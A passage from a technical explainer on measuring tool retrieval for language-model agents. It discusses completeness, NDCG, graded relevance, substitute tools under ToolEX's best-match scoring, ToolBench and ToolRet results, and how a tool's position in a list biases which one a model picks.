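MCP-Bench's tasks use tools from real MCP servers, and the comparison uses 103 of them with a pool of 257 tools. The benchmark doesn't label the tools for each task, so Zhang used those named in the task's detailed description and dependency notes. These tools belong to one plan for the task, and other plans might also work.

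The table gives completeness at K = 16 and the median number of language-model calls that each search took.

| Method | How it searches | AppWorld | MCP-Bench | Model calls per request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | Matches words | 0% | 12.6% | 0 |
| bge-base | Matches meanings | 2.0% | 27.2% | 0 |
| e5-base | Matches meanings | 6.4% | 33.0% | 0 |
| Decomposition | A model splits the request, then bge-base searches for each part | 3.5% | 35.9% | 1 |
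| MCP-Zero | A model names the servers and operations it wants, then bge-base matches them | 0% | 24.3% | 1 |
| Graph-of-Skills | Follows links between tools that feed one another | 9.6% | 24.3% | 0, after calls to build the graph |
| AnyTool | Model agents browse the apps or servers, then their tools | 30.1% | 39.8% | 31 on AppWorld, 38 on MCP-Bench |
| COLT | Learns from labelled requests which tools go together | 32.8% | 58.3% | 0 |

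Only AnyTool and COLT found all the needed tools for more than a tenth of the AppWorld requests. AnyTool used about 100,000 tokens and five minutes on a typical request. COLT made no model calls during a search, but it had to train on labelled requests for the same pool, 90 for AppWorld and about 75 for each round of MCP-Bench. The two did not differ significantly on AppWorld, and COLT did clearly better on MCP-Bench.

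COLT's average on MCP-Bench hides a steep drop, as the ToolRet averages do. COLT found the complete set of needed tools for 78% of the tasks that use one server, 47% of those that use two and 17% of those that use three. AnyTool found the complete set for 28% of the three-server tasks, but there were only 18 of these, so the difference is two tasks.

Decomposition adds a model call to the same retriever as plain bge-base, which raised recall on AppWorld from 19% to 42% but completeness only from 2.0% to 3.5%. In follow-up runs with an AppWorld agent, incomplete tool lists almost always led to failed tasks, so most of the extra recall would probably have made no difference to the user. Substitutes like X2 don't explain the low scores, because AppWorld's labels already include the known alternatives, and there are very few.

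The methods failed for different reasons. COLT often ranked the missing tools just below the cutoff. Of the APIs it missed, 58% on AppWorld and 90% on MCP-Bench were in places 17 to 50. A longer list, or a second model to re-rank the top 50, could recover many of them. AnyTool usually found the API that the request named but stopped before collecting the ones that supply its inputs. This was the main cause of 162 of its 241 incomplete lists. A larger K would not help, because most of its lists had fewer than 16 APIs. BM25 and the two semantic retrievers mostly missed the named API itself.

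Some of the scores are unfair to the methods. MCP-Zero normally asks for tools one at a time while the agent works, but Zhang's test made it ask for everything at the start. On AppWorld, it typically made one request and got back three APIs, while the median task needs six. AnyTool's results depend on the model that does the browsing, and Zhang used only one, DeepSeek-V3.2. The semantic retrievers were small, and larger ones would presumably do better.

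A bigger limitation is that most of these tests search with the user's request as written, whereas a working agent can write its own searches. Partee and colleagues ran multi-step office tasks in which an agent described what it needed and received tools from a pool of 100. The first search returned every required tool in 304 of 327 sessions, or 93%. On ToolRet, where the pool is far larger and the search text is the user's own, the same system's completeness@10 was 45%. They attribute only one of the 24 missed calls in the office tasks to the ranking, and most of the others to how the agent divided up the task, since it can't receive a tool for a step it never described.

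## NDCG: does the order of the tools matter?

Recall and completeness ignore the order of the first K tools. A shortlist scores the same whether the right tool is first or fifth. NDCG@K, short for normalised discounted cumulative gain, gives a relevant tool more credit the higher it ranks. It runs from 0 to 1, though papers often multiply it by 100.

NDCG comes from document search. Järvelin and Kekäläinen (2002) noted in *Cumulated gain-based indicators of IR performance* that most experiments of the time treated all relevant documents as equal. At TREC, an American series of search evaluations, one pertinent sentence was enough for a document to count as relevant. A system that found excellent documents could therefore score no better than one that found barely useful ones. Järvelin and Kekäläinen wanted a score that depended on how useful each result was and how early it appeared.

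### Building the score

Each tool in the list first gets a gain, a number for how useful it is. With yes-or-no labels, the gain is 1 for a labelled tool and 0 for any other. The discount then divides the gain by a number that grows with the tool's rank r, usually log₂(r + 1). Adding up the results for the first K ranks gives the discounted cumulative gain, or DCG:

DCG@K = sum over ranks r = 1 to K of gain(r) / log₂(r + 1)

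DCG has no fixed maximum, because a request with more relevant tools can earn more. The last step therefore divides it by the DCG of an ideal list, which has the most useful tools in the pool in the best order:

NDCG@K = DCG@K of the actual list / DCG@K of the ideal list

The table shows this calculation for the earlier gold-and-shares list: M, a news feed, S, X2 (the unlabelled exchange-rate tool) and a calendar. The labelled tools are M, S and X.

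| Rank | Divisor | Actual list | Credit | Ideal list | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | M | 1.000 | M | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1.585 | News | 0 | S | 0.631 |
| 3 | 2.000 | S | 0.500 | X | 0.500 |
| 4 | 2.322 | X2 | 0 | Any other tool | 0 |
| 5 | 2.585 | Calendar | 0 | Any other tool | 0 |
| Sum | | | 1.500 | | 2.131 |

NDCG@5 is 1.5 / 2.131, or 0.70. Swapping S and the news feed would raise it to 0.77 but leave recall at 2/3.

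The ideal list includes X even though the retriever missed it. If the ideal list were only the best ordering of the tools the retriever returned, a list of M and S would score 1, and a retriever could improve its score by finding fewer relevant tools.

Something similar still happens when K is small, because the cut-off applies to the ideal list too. With K = 2, a list of M and S is ideal and scores 1, although the model can't convert the total into yuan. NDCG can also fall as K grows, which recall never does. For example, the list in the table scores 1 at K = 1, then 0.61 at K = 2 and 0.70 at K = 3.

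Järvelin and Kekäläinen's own discount was slightly different. They divided by log₂(r), starting at rank 2 because the logarithm of 1 is zero. The logarithm of 2 is 1, so the first two ranks both earn full credit. The list in the table scores 0.62 under that formula instead of 0.70. Two papers can therefore report different NDCG scores for the same ranking.

### Graded relevance

Graded relevance means labels with several levels of usefulness, such as 0 to 3. Järvelin and Kekäläinen used the grade itself as the gain. A later version, now common, uses a gain of 2^g − 1 for a grade of g, so grades of 1, 2 and 3 become gains of 1, 3 and 7, and the best results count for much more.

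Neither scale is the natural one. In *Graded Relevance Assessments and Graded Relevance Measures of NTCIR* (2019), a survey of a Japanese series of search evaluations, Sakai notes that a TREC task in 2000 gave a highly relevant document 100 times the value of a relevant one. Sakai also explains why evaluators can't replace graded relevance with a threshold above which every document counts as relevant. If only highly relevant documents count, a list of partly relevant ones scores the same as a list of irrelevant ones, and if partly relevant documents count too, it scores the same as a list of highly relevant ones.

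With grades, X2 would get some credit in the gold-and-shares example. Suppose an assessor gives M, S and X a grade of 2 and X2 a grade of 1. Under the 2^g − 1 rule, the gains are 3 and 1. The actual list then has a DCG of 3 + 1.5 + 0.431 = 4.931, the ideal list has 6.824, and NDCG is 0.72. With linear gain, NDCG would be 0.73.

The increase from 0.70 is small, partly because the ideal list has also changed. It is now M, S, X, X2, which includes both exchange-rate tools even though one is enough to answer the request. A shortlist of M, S, X and two useless tools has everything the model needs but scores only 0.94 because X2 is missing.

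The formula adds up the value of each tool separately, so it doesn't account for one tool making another redundant. As a result, a less useful list can score higher. A list with M, X and X2 at the top and no share-price tool scores 0.79, while the original list scores only 0.72, even though it has M, S and X2 and could answer the whole request.

Researchers in document search have already dealt with redundancy. Sakai describes a measure for question answering that groups equivalent answers. When the question is who was in the Beatles, a system that returns both "Ringo Starr" and "Richard Starkey" gets credit for only one of them. Another measure, DIN-nDCG, is for ambiguous queries. When a meaning needs only one good result, it ignores any after the first. But it leaves the ideal list unchanged, so if a tool benchmark adopted the same rule, no list for the gold-and-shares request could score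 1.

The best-known scores for tool retrieval don't use graded labels. ToolBench's labels are yes-or-no, and so are those that Shi and colleagues took from existing datasets for ToolRet. When the grade g can only be 0 or 1, 2^g − 1 equals g, so the two forms of gain are the same. Even if a paper gives the graded formula, every tool still counts as either right or wrong. This removes much of Järvelin and Kekäläinen's reason for inventing the measure and leaves only the discount for lower ranks.

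Relevance grades might help in the ToolRet benchmark. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that merging datasets put tools with overlapping functions into one pool, but they argue that the labelled tool is usually still the best fit. For example, a search tool with a language setting suits a request for news articles in Chinese better than a general search tool does. Grades could record that preference while still scoring the general search tool above a calendar. But someone would have to assign the grades, and the pool has more than 43,000 tools.

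### High scores for unusable lists

Even with yes-or-no labels, a list that lacks a needed tool may get a higher NDCG than one that includes every needed tool. If M and S are in the first two places and X is missing, NDCG@5 is 1.631 / 2.131, or 0.77. If M, S and X are in places three to five, it is 1.318 / 2.131, or 0.62. Completeness@5 is 0 for the first list and 1 for the second.

This happens because a missing tool lowers the score only by the credit it would have earned. When a request has three labelled tools, the last of them accounts for 23% of the ideal score. With six, the last accounts for only 11%, so a list that starts with five of the tools and omits the sixth still scores 0.89. If the request needs a chain of calls in which each step depends on the one before, that list will probably fail despite its very good score.

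NDCG and completeness can also rank real systems differently. *Beyond Single-Shot* (Fang and Glass, 2026) compares ways of improving a retriever on the parts of ToolRet that came from sources outside the training data. One was a re-ranker, a slower model that reads the request together with each of the top 20 tools and sorts them again. Another was a small model that added a rough plan to the request before the search. The re-ranker scored higher on NDCG@10 (34.0 against 33.2), but the added plan scored higher on completeness@10 (31.1% against 29.7%). These gaps are small, but a developer choosing between the two methods would pick a different one depending on the measure.

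### A discount made for human readers

Järvelin and Kekäläinen based the discount on how people read search results. The further down a document is, the less likely a person is to look at it, because reading takes time and effort and the earlier documents may already have given the answer. They chose a logarithmic discount because it lowers a document's value gradually, which allows for persistent readers. In their formula, a document at rank 1,024 still keeps a tenth of its value.

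The cut-off at K is much harsher than the discount. With K = 10, a tool in tenth place counts for 29% of its gain, and a tool in eleventh place counts for nothing. *A Theoretical Analysis of NDCG Type Ranking Measures* (2013) raises the question of why anyone would combine a slow discount with an abrupt cut-off. For tools, the cut-off is easier to justify than the discount, because the model receives the first ten tools all at once and can't call the eleventh.

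The discount was an assumption that needed testing even for people. In *On Search Engine Evaluation Metrics*, Sirotkin (2012) argued that researchers shouldn't give a measure a real-life meaning until they have checked that it has one. He tested whether a measure could pick out which of two result lists a person preferred. The equivalent question for a language model is whether a tool's place in the prompt changes what the model does.

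The position of a relevant document in the prompt affects how well models use it, but not in the way NDCG scores position. In *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs*, Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) took 500 questions and moved one relevant passage through a set of irrelevant ones in the prompt of a small model, Qwen 7B. The model's accuracy followed a U shape and was lowest when the passage was in the middle. NDCG fell steadily from the first position to the last, so it was lowest for the last position, even though the model did better there than in the middle.

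They also gave each of six models one relevant passage and four irrelevant ones. Accuracy was 5 to 9 points lower when the irrelevant passages were misleading rather than harmless, although NDCG was the same in both cases. Their alternative measure, one version of which ignores position, subtracts credit for misleading passages. It correlated up to 36% more strongly with the accuracy of the final answers than the traditional measures did.

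*Practical RAG Evaluation* (2025) also proposes a main score that ignores order. The score measures how much of the most useful available evidence is in the top K, which is close to weighted recall. The paper recommends separately reporting any harm from order or misleading passages.

In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a tool's position in a list affects how often models choose it. They built ten groups of five interchangeable APIs, such as five weather services, and wrote 100 requests for each group. They ran every request five times, rotating the list so that each API came first once. They then measured how far each model's choices differed from an even spread across the five positions. A model that chose every position equally often would score 0, and one that always chose the same position would score 0.8.

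None of the seven models listed spread its choices evenly. Scores ranged from 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model to 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, with GPT-4.1 mini at 0.42. A model that favoured only the first position would score 0.50 if it chose that position about 70% of the time. Position generally had a strong effect when a model had no favourite API and a weak effect when it had one.

Position also affected the choice between equal tools in other experiments. *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025) gave GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B two identical tools with identical descriptions, and both models used the first one more. In *Advertising to Agents* (2026), two small OpenAI models chose between identical listings and picked the first 72 percentage points more often than the second. Order mattered most when the listings did not differ in any other way.

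These tests support the discount less than they appear to. In most of them, all the tools could do the job, so the order affected which provider got the call but not whether the user got an answer. NDCG's discount instead concerns whether M comes above or below the news feed. To justify it, an experiment would have to show that models overlook a useful tool because useless ones come first.

*Advertising to Agents* has one result closer to that question, and it goes against NDCG's discount for lower positions. The researchers gave one of the OpenAI models two tools, only one of which could handle the request. The other tool's description praised it but stated a limit too low for the task. In this set-up, the model favoured whichever tool came second, by 71 points. A retriever that put the capable tool first would have scored higher on NDCG but made the model less likely to choose that tool.

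Developers can also remove the effect by shuffling the shortlist before the model receives it, as Blankenstein and colleagues point out. Shuffling spreads any preference for a position evenly over the tools. The model then never receives the retriever's order, so a score based on that order doesn't measure anything in the model's input.

The order is still useful for choosing K. If a retriever nearly always puts the needed tools in the first three places, the developer can show the model three tools instead of ten and save space in the prompt. NDCG rewards such a retriever, but recall or completeness at K = 3, 5 and 10 would give the developer the same information in a more usable form.

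### From ToolBench to ToolRet

NDCG became a standard score for tool retrieval with *ToolLLM* in 2023. Qin and colleagues took BERT, a small language model, and trained it as a retriever on ToolBench's pairs of requests and relevant APIs. Its NDCG@5 averaged 84.9 across three kinds of request, compared with 45.4 for OpenAI's general-purpose text-matching model of the time and 17.0 for BM25. The trained retriever did best on requests for a single provider's tools, at 89.7, and worst on requests that combined providers from one category, at 77.9.

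With yes-or-no relevance labels, NDCG@1 is the share of requests for which the top-ranked tool is labelled relevant. The trained retriever averaged 78.0, so it ranked a relevant API first for about four in five requests.

These scores are now mostly of historical interest, and they were flattering even then because the retriever had been trained on requests like those in the test, while the two baselines had not. *STUN-Bench* (2026) tested ToolBench's released retriever on an independent pool of tools that were not in its training data. The retriever found 0.5% of the needed tools, compared with 0.1% for random choice.

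In 2025, Shi and colleagues published ToolRet, an attempt at a broader test. They merged the tools of 34 datasets into one pool of 36,978 web APIs, 3,794 code functions and 2,443 customised apps documented in ordinary prose. To stop large datasets from dominating, they grouped each dataset's requests by similarity, making as many groups as the dataset had tools, and kept one request from each group. A dataset with 500 requests and 95 tools therefore contributed 95 requests. The overall score gives equal weight to the scores for web APIs, code functions and apps, although web APIs account for almost two-thirds of the requests.

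Each request also comes with an optional instruction that describes the kind of tool to look for, such as one that turns audio into accurate text. The table shows the average NDCG@10 with and without these instructions.

| System | Request alone | Request and instruction |
|---|---|---|
| COLT, trained on earlier tool datasets | 19.3 | 26.8 |
| BM25 | 22.3 | 36.5 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B, a general semantic retriever | 29.0 | 46.0 |
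| NV-Embed-v1, a larger general semantic retriever | 33.8 | 42.7 |
| NV-Embed-v1 with the best re-ranker | 35.5 | 47.5 |

NV-Embed-v1 scored 33.8, the highest of any retriever working from the request alone. Shi and colleagues suggest that models that do well on document search did so poorly here because the requests share few words with the tools' documentation, and because the models had learned to find documents that contain information rather than tools that can do a job.

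Bad ordering explains little of the low score. NV-Embed-v1's recall@10 averaged 42%, so more than half of the labelled tools were not in the first ten. Even a perfect ordering of the tools it found would probably have left its NDCG below 50. The best re-ranker added less than two points, and another, MonoT5, lowered the score from 33.8 to 28.9.

Every retriever in the table scores higher with instructions, but testing with them is less realistic. GPT-4o could see the target tools when it wrote the instructions, and reviewers found that 89% of the instructions described the features of all the target tools. A user doesn't know which tools are in the pool, and an agent that writes its own search has to work out what it needs without such instructions.

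Later systems have scored higher. Zhu and colleagues tested retrievers on ToolRet's requests with fuller tool documentation. Before they rescored the results to credit equivalent tools, the best retriever was Tool-Embed-4B, which was trained specifically to find tools. It reached an NDCG@10 of 55.6 for code functions, 44.6 for web APIs and 55.9 for apps, an average of 52.0.

The rise from 33.8 to 52.0 overstates the progress. In the same tests, NV-Embed-v1 averaged 40.3, so more than a third of the rise comes from the changed conditions. BM25 averaged 39.4, much closer to its earlier score with instructions than to its score without them, which suggests that these tests included the instructions. If so, the fairer starting point is 47.5, the score of the best re-ranked system in 2025, although that system had only the shorter documentation.

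Fang and Glass's ToolQP is a small model that breaks a request into steps and writes searches for each. It receives the results of each search before writing the next, and each tool is ranked by its best position in any search. On the parts of ToolRet unrelated to its training data, ToolQP raised NDCG@10 from 29.8 to 36.9 and completeness@10 from 27.0% to 35.8%. The 36.9 isn't directly comparable with NV-Embed-v1's 33.8, because Fang and Glass left out the web datasets that shared a source with their training data.

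### Why scores on different pools are not comparable

An NDCG score depends on the pool of tools as well as the retriever. Suppose a request needs only M, and the retriever ranks M first in a pool of 100 tools, so NDCG is 1. If the developer adds thousands of tools and two of them rank above M, NDCG falls to 0.5, even though the retriever gives M the same score as before. The drop is larger when the new tools include close but unlabelled substitutes.

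Training on the tool pool can affect NDCG even more than the pool's size does. Fang and Glass also built a version of ToolQP that learned to write out tool definitions in the format of its training data. This version raised NDCG@10 from 43.3 to 63.1 on datasets from the same sources as that data. On datasets from other sources it scored 26.1, lower than the retriever alone (29.8). A developer could not predict from just one of these scores how well the system would work on a new company's tools.

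The same effect probably explains most of the gap between ToolBench's 84.9 and ToolRet's 33.8. Qin and colleagues' retriever had trained on ToolBench's own tools, while NV-Embed-v1 had not trained for either benchmark. BM25, which needs no training, scored 17.0 on ToolBench and 22.3 on ToolRet. These scores are only a rough guide because they use different values of K, but they don't suggest that ToolRet's requests are harder to match with their tools.

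Papers also differ in what they average. *Tool Retrieval Bridge* (2026), which tests retrievers on ToolBench's requests and on a set of vaguer ones, mostly reports the mean of NDCG@5 and NDCG@10. Readers can't compare that mean directly with NDCG@10 alone, even for the same requests and tools.

Running the same retrievers on several pools of tools makes it easy to tell whether a retriever leads on most pools or only one. *Multi-Field Tool Retrieval* (2026) compares retrievers on five separate pools and on a sixth that merges them, including general-purpose retrievers, COLT and ToolBench's own retriever.

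## When several tools would do the same job

Recall, completeness and NDCG all compare a retriever's list with one reference set, which is valid only if each request has exactly one correct set of tools. The gold-and-shares request has more than one, because the unlabelled exchange-rate tool X2 works as well as X. The retriever's list of M, a news feed, S, X2 and a calendar therefore contains every tool required for the request. Accepting X2 in place of X changes all three scores.

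| Measure | Only X accepted | X or X2 accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Recall@5 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Completeness@5 | 0 | 1 |
| NDCG@5 | 0.70 | 0.91 |

NDCG stays below 1 because the news feed still takes second place.

Adding X2 to the reference set wouldn't solve the problem, because the same list would then have a recall of 3/4 and a completeness of 0. The evaluator has to record that X and X2 are alternatives.

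ToolBench's developers saw an early sign of the problem in 2023, when they tested their own model, ToolLLaMA, once with the labelled APIs and once with the top five APIs from their retriever. The pass rate (the share of tasks that a ChatGPT-based judge counted as completed) was slightly higher with the retrieved APIs, at 67.3% compared with 66.7%, even though the retriever had missed some of the labelled ones. The developers explained that the retriever had found similar APIs that worked better than the labelled ones.

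The difference is too small to support that explanation by itself. The pass rate rose in three of the six groups of test tasks and fell in the other three, by 8.5 points in one of them. Still, missing some labelled APIs did little harm on average, which is hard to explain if those APIs had no substitutes.

### How ToolEX finds substitutes

Zhu and colleagues built ToolEX, an automatic method for finding the other sets of tools that could serve a request. They applied it to 7,360 requests from ToolRet, using three language models and a retriever.

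It first splits each request into sub-requests, one for each labelled tool. DeepSeek-V3.2 writes these using the labelled tools' documentation, and must describe each job without naming the tool. For example, it might write "get the current exchange rate from US dollars to Chinese yuan".

The retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-4B, then finds the 20 tools in the pool that best match each sub-request. GPT-4o-mini compares each candidate with the labelled tool. It should accept a candidate only if it performs the same core operation, returns what the sub-request needs, and requires no input that the sub-request can't supply. If GPT-4o-mini is unsure, it should answer no.

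Finally, ToolEX combines the accepted tools into complete sets. If X2 is the only substitute in the gold-and-shares example, the two possible sets are {M, S, X} and {M, S, X2}. Claude Sonnet 5 checks each set against the whole request and rejects any that leaves part of it undone.

GPT-4o-mini accepted an average of 4.2 tools per sub-request, including the labelled one. After the final check, requests had an average of 5.3 valid sets, and 75.2% of requests had at least one valid set besides the original.

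### Scoring by the best match

Zhu and colleagues call the relabelled benchmark ToolEQ. To score a retriever's list L, they compare it with each valid set C in turn and keep the highest score:

best-match score(L) = maximum over valid sets C of score(L, C)

They do this separately for NDCG, recall and completeness. If a request has only one valid set, the result equals the ordinary score.

Unlike graded relevance, this rule gives no credit for redundant tools. A list that starts with M, X and X2 but has no share-price tool has an NDCG@5 of 0.77, below the original list's 0.91. X2, the second exchange-rate tool, adds nothing to the score because no valid set contains both X and X2.

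The table shows the NDCG@10 of ten retrievers, averaged over ToolRet's three kinds of tool. The gains are calculated from unrounded figures. The two Tool-Embed models are versions of Qwen3-Embedding trained further on tool retrieval.

| Retriever | Original set only | Best match | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GritLM-7B | 31.8 | 36.8 | 5.0 |
| e5-mistral-7b | 39.1 | 45.5 | 6.3 |
| BM25 | 39.4 | 45.4 | 6.0 |
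| NV-Embed-v1 | 40.3 | 44.9 | 4.6 |
| gte-Qwen2-1.5B | 42.2 | 47.8 | 5.6 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 42.7 | 50.2 | 7.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-4B | 44.9 | 53.3 | 8.5 |
| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | 45.8 | 54.3 | 8.5 |
| Tool-Embed-0.6B | 49.2 | 54.7 | 5.5 |
| Tool-Embed-4B | 52.0 | 57.1 | 5.1 |

The eight general retrievers gained an average of 6.5 points. For 14.5% of the requests that had substitutes, Qwen3-Embedding-4B ranked a substitute in the first ten but not the labelled tool. The ordinary scores count all of these requests as misses.

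The new labels hardly changed the ranking of the retrievers, though. The top six kept their order, and the biggest move was NV-Embed-v1's fall from seventh to ninth. Substitutes don't explain most of the failures either. Tool-Embed-4B had the highest completeness@10 under both sets of labels, and its score rose only from 51% to 54%. Even with credit for every substitute that ToolEX found, it failed to return a full set for almost half of the requests.

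### Does the gain from fine-tuning disappear?

Fine-tuning (further training on a particular task) appears less useful under the new labels. With the original labels, the fine-tuned Tool-Embed-0.6B beat the untuned Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B by 6.4 points, and Tool-Embed-4B beat Qwen3-Embedding-4B by 7.2. Best-match scoring cut these leads to 4.5 and 3.8 points, reductions of 30% and 47%. On code functions, Tool-Embed-4B went from leading by 2.1 points to trailing by 0.3.

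Zhu and colleagues conclude that the missing part was not a real improvement. They argue that fine-tuning trained the retrievers to prefer the tools the benchmark labels as correct, which raised the original scores even when another tool would have worked.

Another possible explanation is that the new labels favored retrievers that rank tools similarly to Qwen3-Embedding-4B, which supplied the candidates. A substitute could get a label only if that retriever had ranked it in the top 20 for its sub-request. The three Qwen3-Embedding models gained 7.5 to 8.5 points, while no other retriever gained more than 6.3.

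The Tool-Embed models gained about as much as the five general retrievers from other families. Tool-Embed-4B's average lead over those five fell only from 13.5 to 13.1 points. The lost lead is therefore specific to the comparison with Qwen3-Embedding, the family that supplied the candidates. Choosing candidates with several unrelated retrievers would show how much of the 30 to 47% comes from the original labels and how much from the new ones.

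One result counts against this alternative. Zhu and colleagues also applied ToolEX to SkillRet, a benchmark for finding skills, which are packaged instructions that an agent can load for a task. The two Qwen3-Embedding models they tested on it gained about as much as the other general retrievers, but most of the gain from fine-tuning also remained. The large fine-tuned model's lead over its untrained counterpart shrank from 24.4 points to 21.0, and the small model's lead grew from 3.3 to 3.8. The 30 to 47% figure therefore comes from one pair of models on one benchmark, and may not hold for fine-tuning in general.

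### Are the substitutes real?

Best-match scoring can never lower a score, because the original set is still one of the valid sets. Higher scores therefore don't show that the substitutes work. Tools wrongly listed as substitutes would raise scores too, especially those that resemble the labelled tool but can't replace it, since retrievers tend to rank them highly.

ToolEX identifies substitutes mainly by having language models judge the tools from their documentation. It never calls a tool to see what it returns. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this may let in false substitutes and that they have only spot-checked the labels by hand. They describe a procedure for a fuller audit, with two reviewers for each set and a third to settle disagreements, but don't report what share of the sets would pass.

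Small judge models can be lenient. *Better Retrievers, Worse Labels* (2026), a paper on document search, tested judges with passages taken from unrelated conversations. The small judges accepted 7% to 31% of these passages as enough to answer the question. One of the two larger judges accepted none, and the other accepted 4%.

Those rates may not apply to GPT-4o-mini judging tools. But even a low error rate would matter, because the judge considers about 19 unlabelled candidates for each sub-request. If it wrongly accepted 7% of the unsuitable ones, about 1.2 of the 3.2 substitutes it accepts on average would be unsuitable. The final check by Claude Sonnet 5 might catch some of them.

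*ETOM* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2025) also grouped interchangeable tools, using a pool of 2,375 from real MCP servers. A language model compared tools with similar descriptions and produced 145 groups. The researchers then tested the groups against actual requests and had people examine the doubtful cases, which left 95 groups.

One of the original groups contained the list_note tools of two note-taking services, Notion and HackMD. The tools have similar descriptions, but when a user asks to find documents in HackMD, the Notion tool searches the wrong account. The reviewers separated the two tools and grouped HackMD's list_note with HackMD's list_document instead. Dong and colleagues count any tool in the right group as a correct choice.

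Zhu and colleagues tested their substitutes on 568 ToolBench tasks by replacing the labelled APIs with sets that ToolEX had found and measuring the pass rate. The substitute sets beat the labelled ones in all six task categories, by 3.5 to 6.5 points, and beat the APIs chosen by ToolBench's own retriever by 1.0 to 6.9 points.

Categories average 95 tasks, so each lead over the labelled sets is only about three to six tasks. But if there were no real difference, the substitutes would lead in all six categories only about once in 64 tries. They may win because ToolBench's developers sampled the labelled APIs with little regard to quality, whereas ToolEX selects tools whose documentation closely matches the job. Zhu and colleagues reasonably treat the result as evidence that many of the substitutes are usable, but it doesn't show how many of the individual labels are right, because a few very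 good substitutes could make up for some bad ones.

ToolEX also can't correct a reference set that was wrong from the start. In *What Affects the Stability of Tool Learning?*, Huang, Shi and colleagues (2024; not the MetaTool team) found that ToolBench's recorded solutions mix correct tools with irrelevant ones, and they had experts pick out the correct tools for 400 tasks. ToolEX treats the original reference set as correct and looks for substitutes for every tool in it. If that set includes a tool the request doesn't need, every set it accepts will include that tool or a substitute for it.

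### Equal function, unequal service

Even a correct substitute tool may be a worse choice. In *Latency-Quality Routing for Functionally Equivalent Tools in LLM Agents*, Chu, Xiang and Zhang (2026) compared Tavily, Brave and DuckDuckGo, three web-search providers that an agent can call in exactly the same way. They sent 200 trivia and general-knowledge questions to each and had a language model answer from the results.

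The providers differed in price, speed, reliability and answer quality. In a separate speed test, Brave took 0.3 to 0.7 seconds on average, depending on how busy it was, and DuckDuckGo took 2.2 to 2.8. Tavily and Brave had average scores for answer quality within about one point of each other, but the best provider varied from question to question. All three did equally well on 85 of the 200 questions and differed widely on 106.

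In another test, Chu and colleagues treated two language models and a search-based system as equivalent because all three accept a question and return an answer. The three systems' accuracy was 64%, 52% and 12%. Under labels based on documentation, all three might well count as equally correct choices.

Permissions can also rule out a substitute. In the system Partee and colleagues describe, a call goes through only if the organisation has allowed the agent to use that tool and the user has agreed to connect the service behind it. If the user hasn't agreed, the agent gets a link for requesting permission instead of a result. In such a system, X2 can replace X only for users who have access to it. A benchmark with one list of substitutes for everyone can't account for this, but a company testing its own agent can leave out the tools its users can't reach.

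Some tools work only with others from the same provider. An agent that finds an issue in Linear can't edit it with another project tracker's tool, because the second tracker has no record of that issue. Similarly, a login token issued by one service won't work with another. In the gold-and-shares example, any exchange-rate tool will work with any metal-price tool because they pass only numbers, but an agent that replaces one tool in a chain of Linear calls has to replace them all.

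Zhu and colleagues say that ToolEX's final check rejects tool sets that would pass a token or an identifier from one platform to another. The prompt they print doesn't include this check. It instructs Claude to assume that such values pass between tools at runtime, adding "you do not need to verify that explicitly". ToolEQ may therefore count some unusable mixtures as valid. This can't affect requests that need only one tool, which make up more than half of ToolRet.

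### Similar wording is not equal function

A random sample of real tools appears to contradict the finding that substitutes are common. In *What a Random Draw from the MCP Registry Contains*, Afsar (2026) drew 400 servers from a group of 7,258 in the official MCP registry that run on the user's own machine. Only 195 started. They offered 2,766 tools, and Afsar compared their names and descriptions by the words and word pairs they share.

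At the loosest threshold (a similarity of 0.70 on a scale from 0 to 1), 2.8% of the tools had a near-duplicate. Every near-duplicate was on the same server as the tool it resembled, usually in a family of tools such as one that lists records and one that fetches a single record. In the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, 16.7% of the tool definitions had a near-duplicate, almost always in a separate task.

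Afsar measured how similar the tools' wording was, while Zhu and colleagues were looking for tools that do the same job, so the sample doesn't refute ToolEX. One exchange-rate tool might be described as "returns the latest forex quote for a currency pair", and another as "converts money between 170 currencies". These descriptions share hardly any words, but either tool would serve the gold-and-shares request. The Notion and HackMD tools, by contrast, have similar wording but different uses. Afsar states that the measure treats two tools as distinct if they do the same thing in different words.

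Tools with different descriptions can also share copied code. Kim, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Tool Cloning in Agentic-AI Ecosystems*, compared the source code of 7,508 MCP repositories using two measures of similarity. For each measure, they checked by hand 20 of the most similar pairs from different developers, and found that 12 were clones for one measure and 17 for the other. Pairs this similar are rare, however, with fewer than 800 of about 29 million in the most similar group on each measure. Copied code also doesn't guarantee the same function, since a developer can copy a server and connect it to a different service.

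Afsar's sample is also too small to find most duplicates. Afsar drew about 5.5% of the 7,258 servers, and about half of those started. If a tool in the sample had exactly one duplicate on another of the 7,258 servers, the chance that the sample included it was only about 3%. The result rules out near-identical descriptions on most servers, but a modest number of tools could still be duplicated.

The sample gives a reason to doubt that real pools have as many substitutes as ToolRet, which merges tools from dozens of datasets. For a request about historical events on a given date, Zhu and colleagues list four unlabelled substitutes. Three of them, "/v1/historicalevents", "v1_historicalevents" and "Historical Events by API Ninjas", look like one company's service under different names. A developer connecting an agent to that service would probably add it only once.

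The amount by which a single reference set understates a retriever therefore depends on how many alternatives the pool contains. In AppWorld, where the labelled APIs have few alternatives, Zhang's agent completed only two of the 39 tasks with incomplete tool lists, so a completeness score of 0 was correct for nearly all of those lists. Zhu and colleagues recommend reporting scores for both the original set and the best match. The first is a cautious estimate and the second an optimistic one, though neither is a guaranteed limit while the labels contain errors.

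Labeling only one tool as correct also affects tests of which tool a model chooses from the shortlist. Blankenstein and colleagues tested models on groups of five interchangeable APIs and found that spreading a model's choices evenly would have meant moving 25% to 37% of them to a different API. For geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates, the models they compared mostly chose the same API. The best predictor of a model's choice was how closely an API's description matched the request in meaning. If a benchmark labels only one of five such APIs as correct, a model can lose points because another provider wrote a better description.

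## Plan accuracy: comparing a plan with a reference plan

A reference plan specifies the order of the calls or the links between them as well as the tools, so a good plan can differ from its reference in more ways than a good set of tools can. "Plan accuracy" is a loose name for several methods of comparing a plan with a reference plan, and these methods can rank the same two plans differently.

### Steps, sequences and graphs

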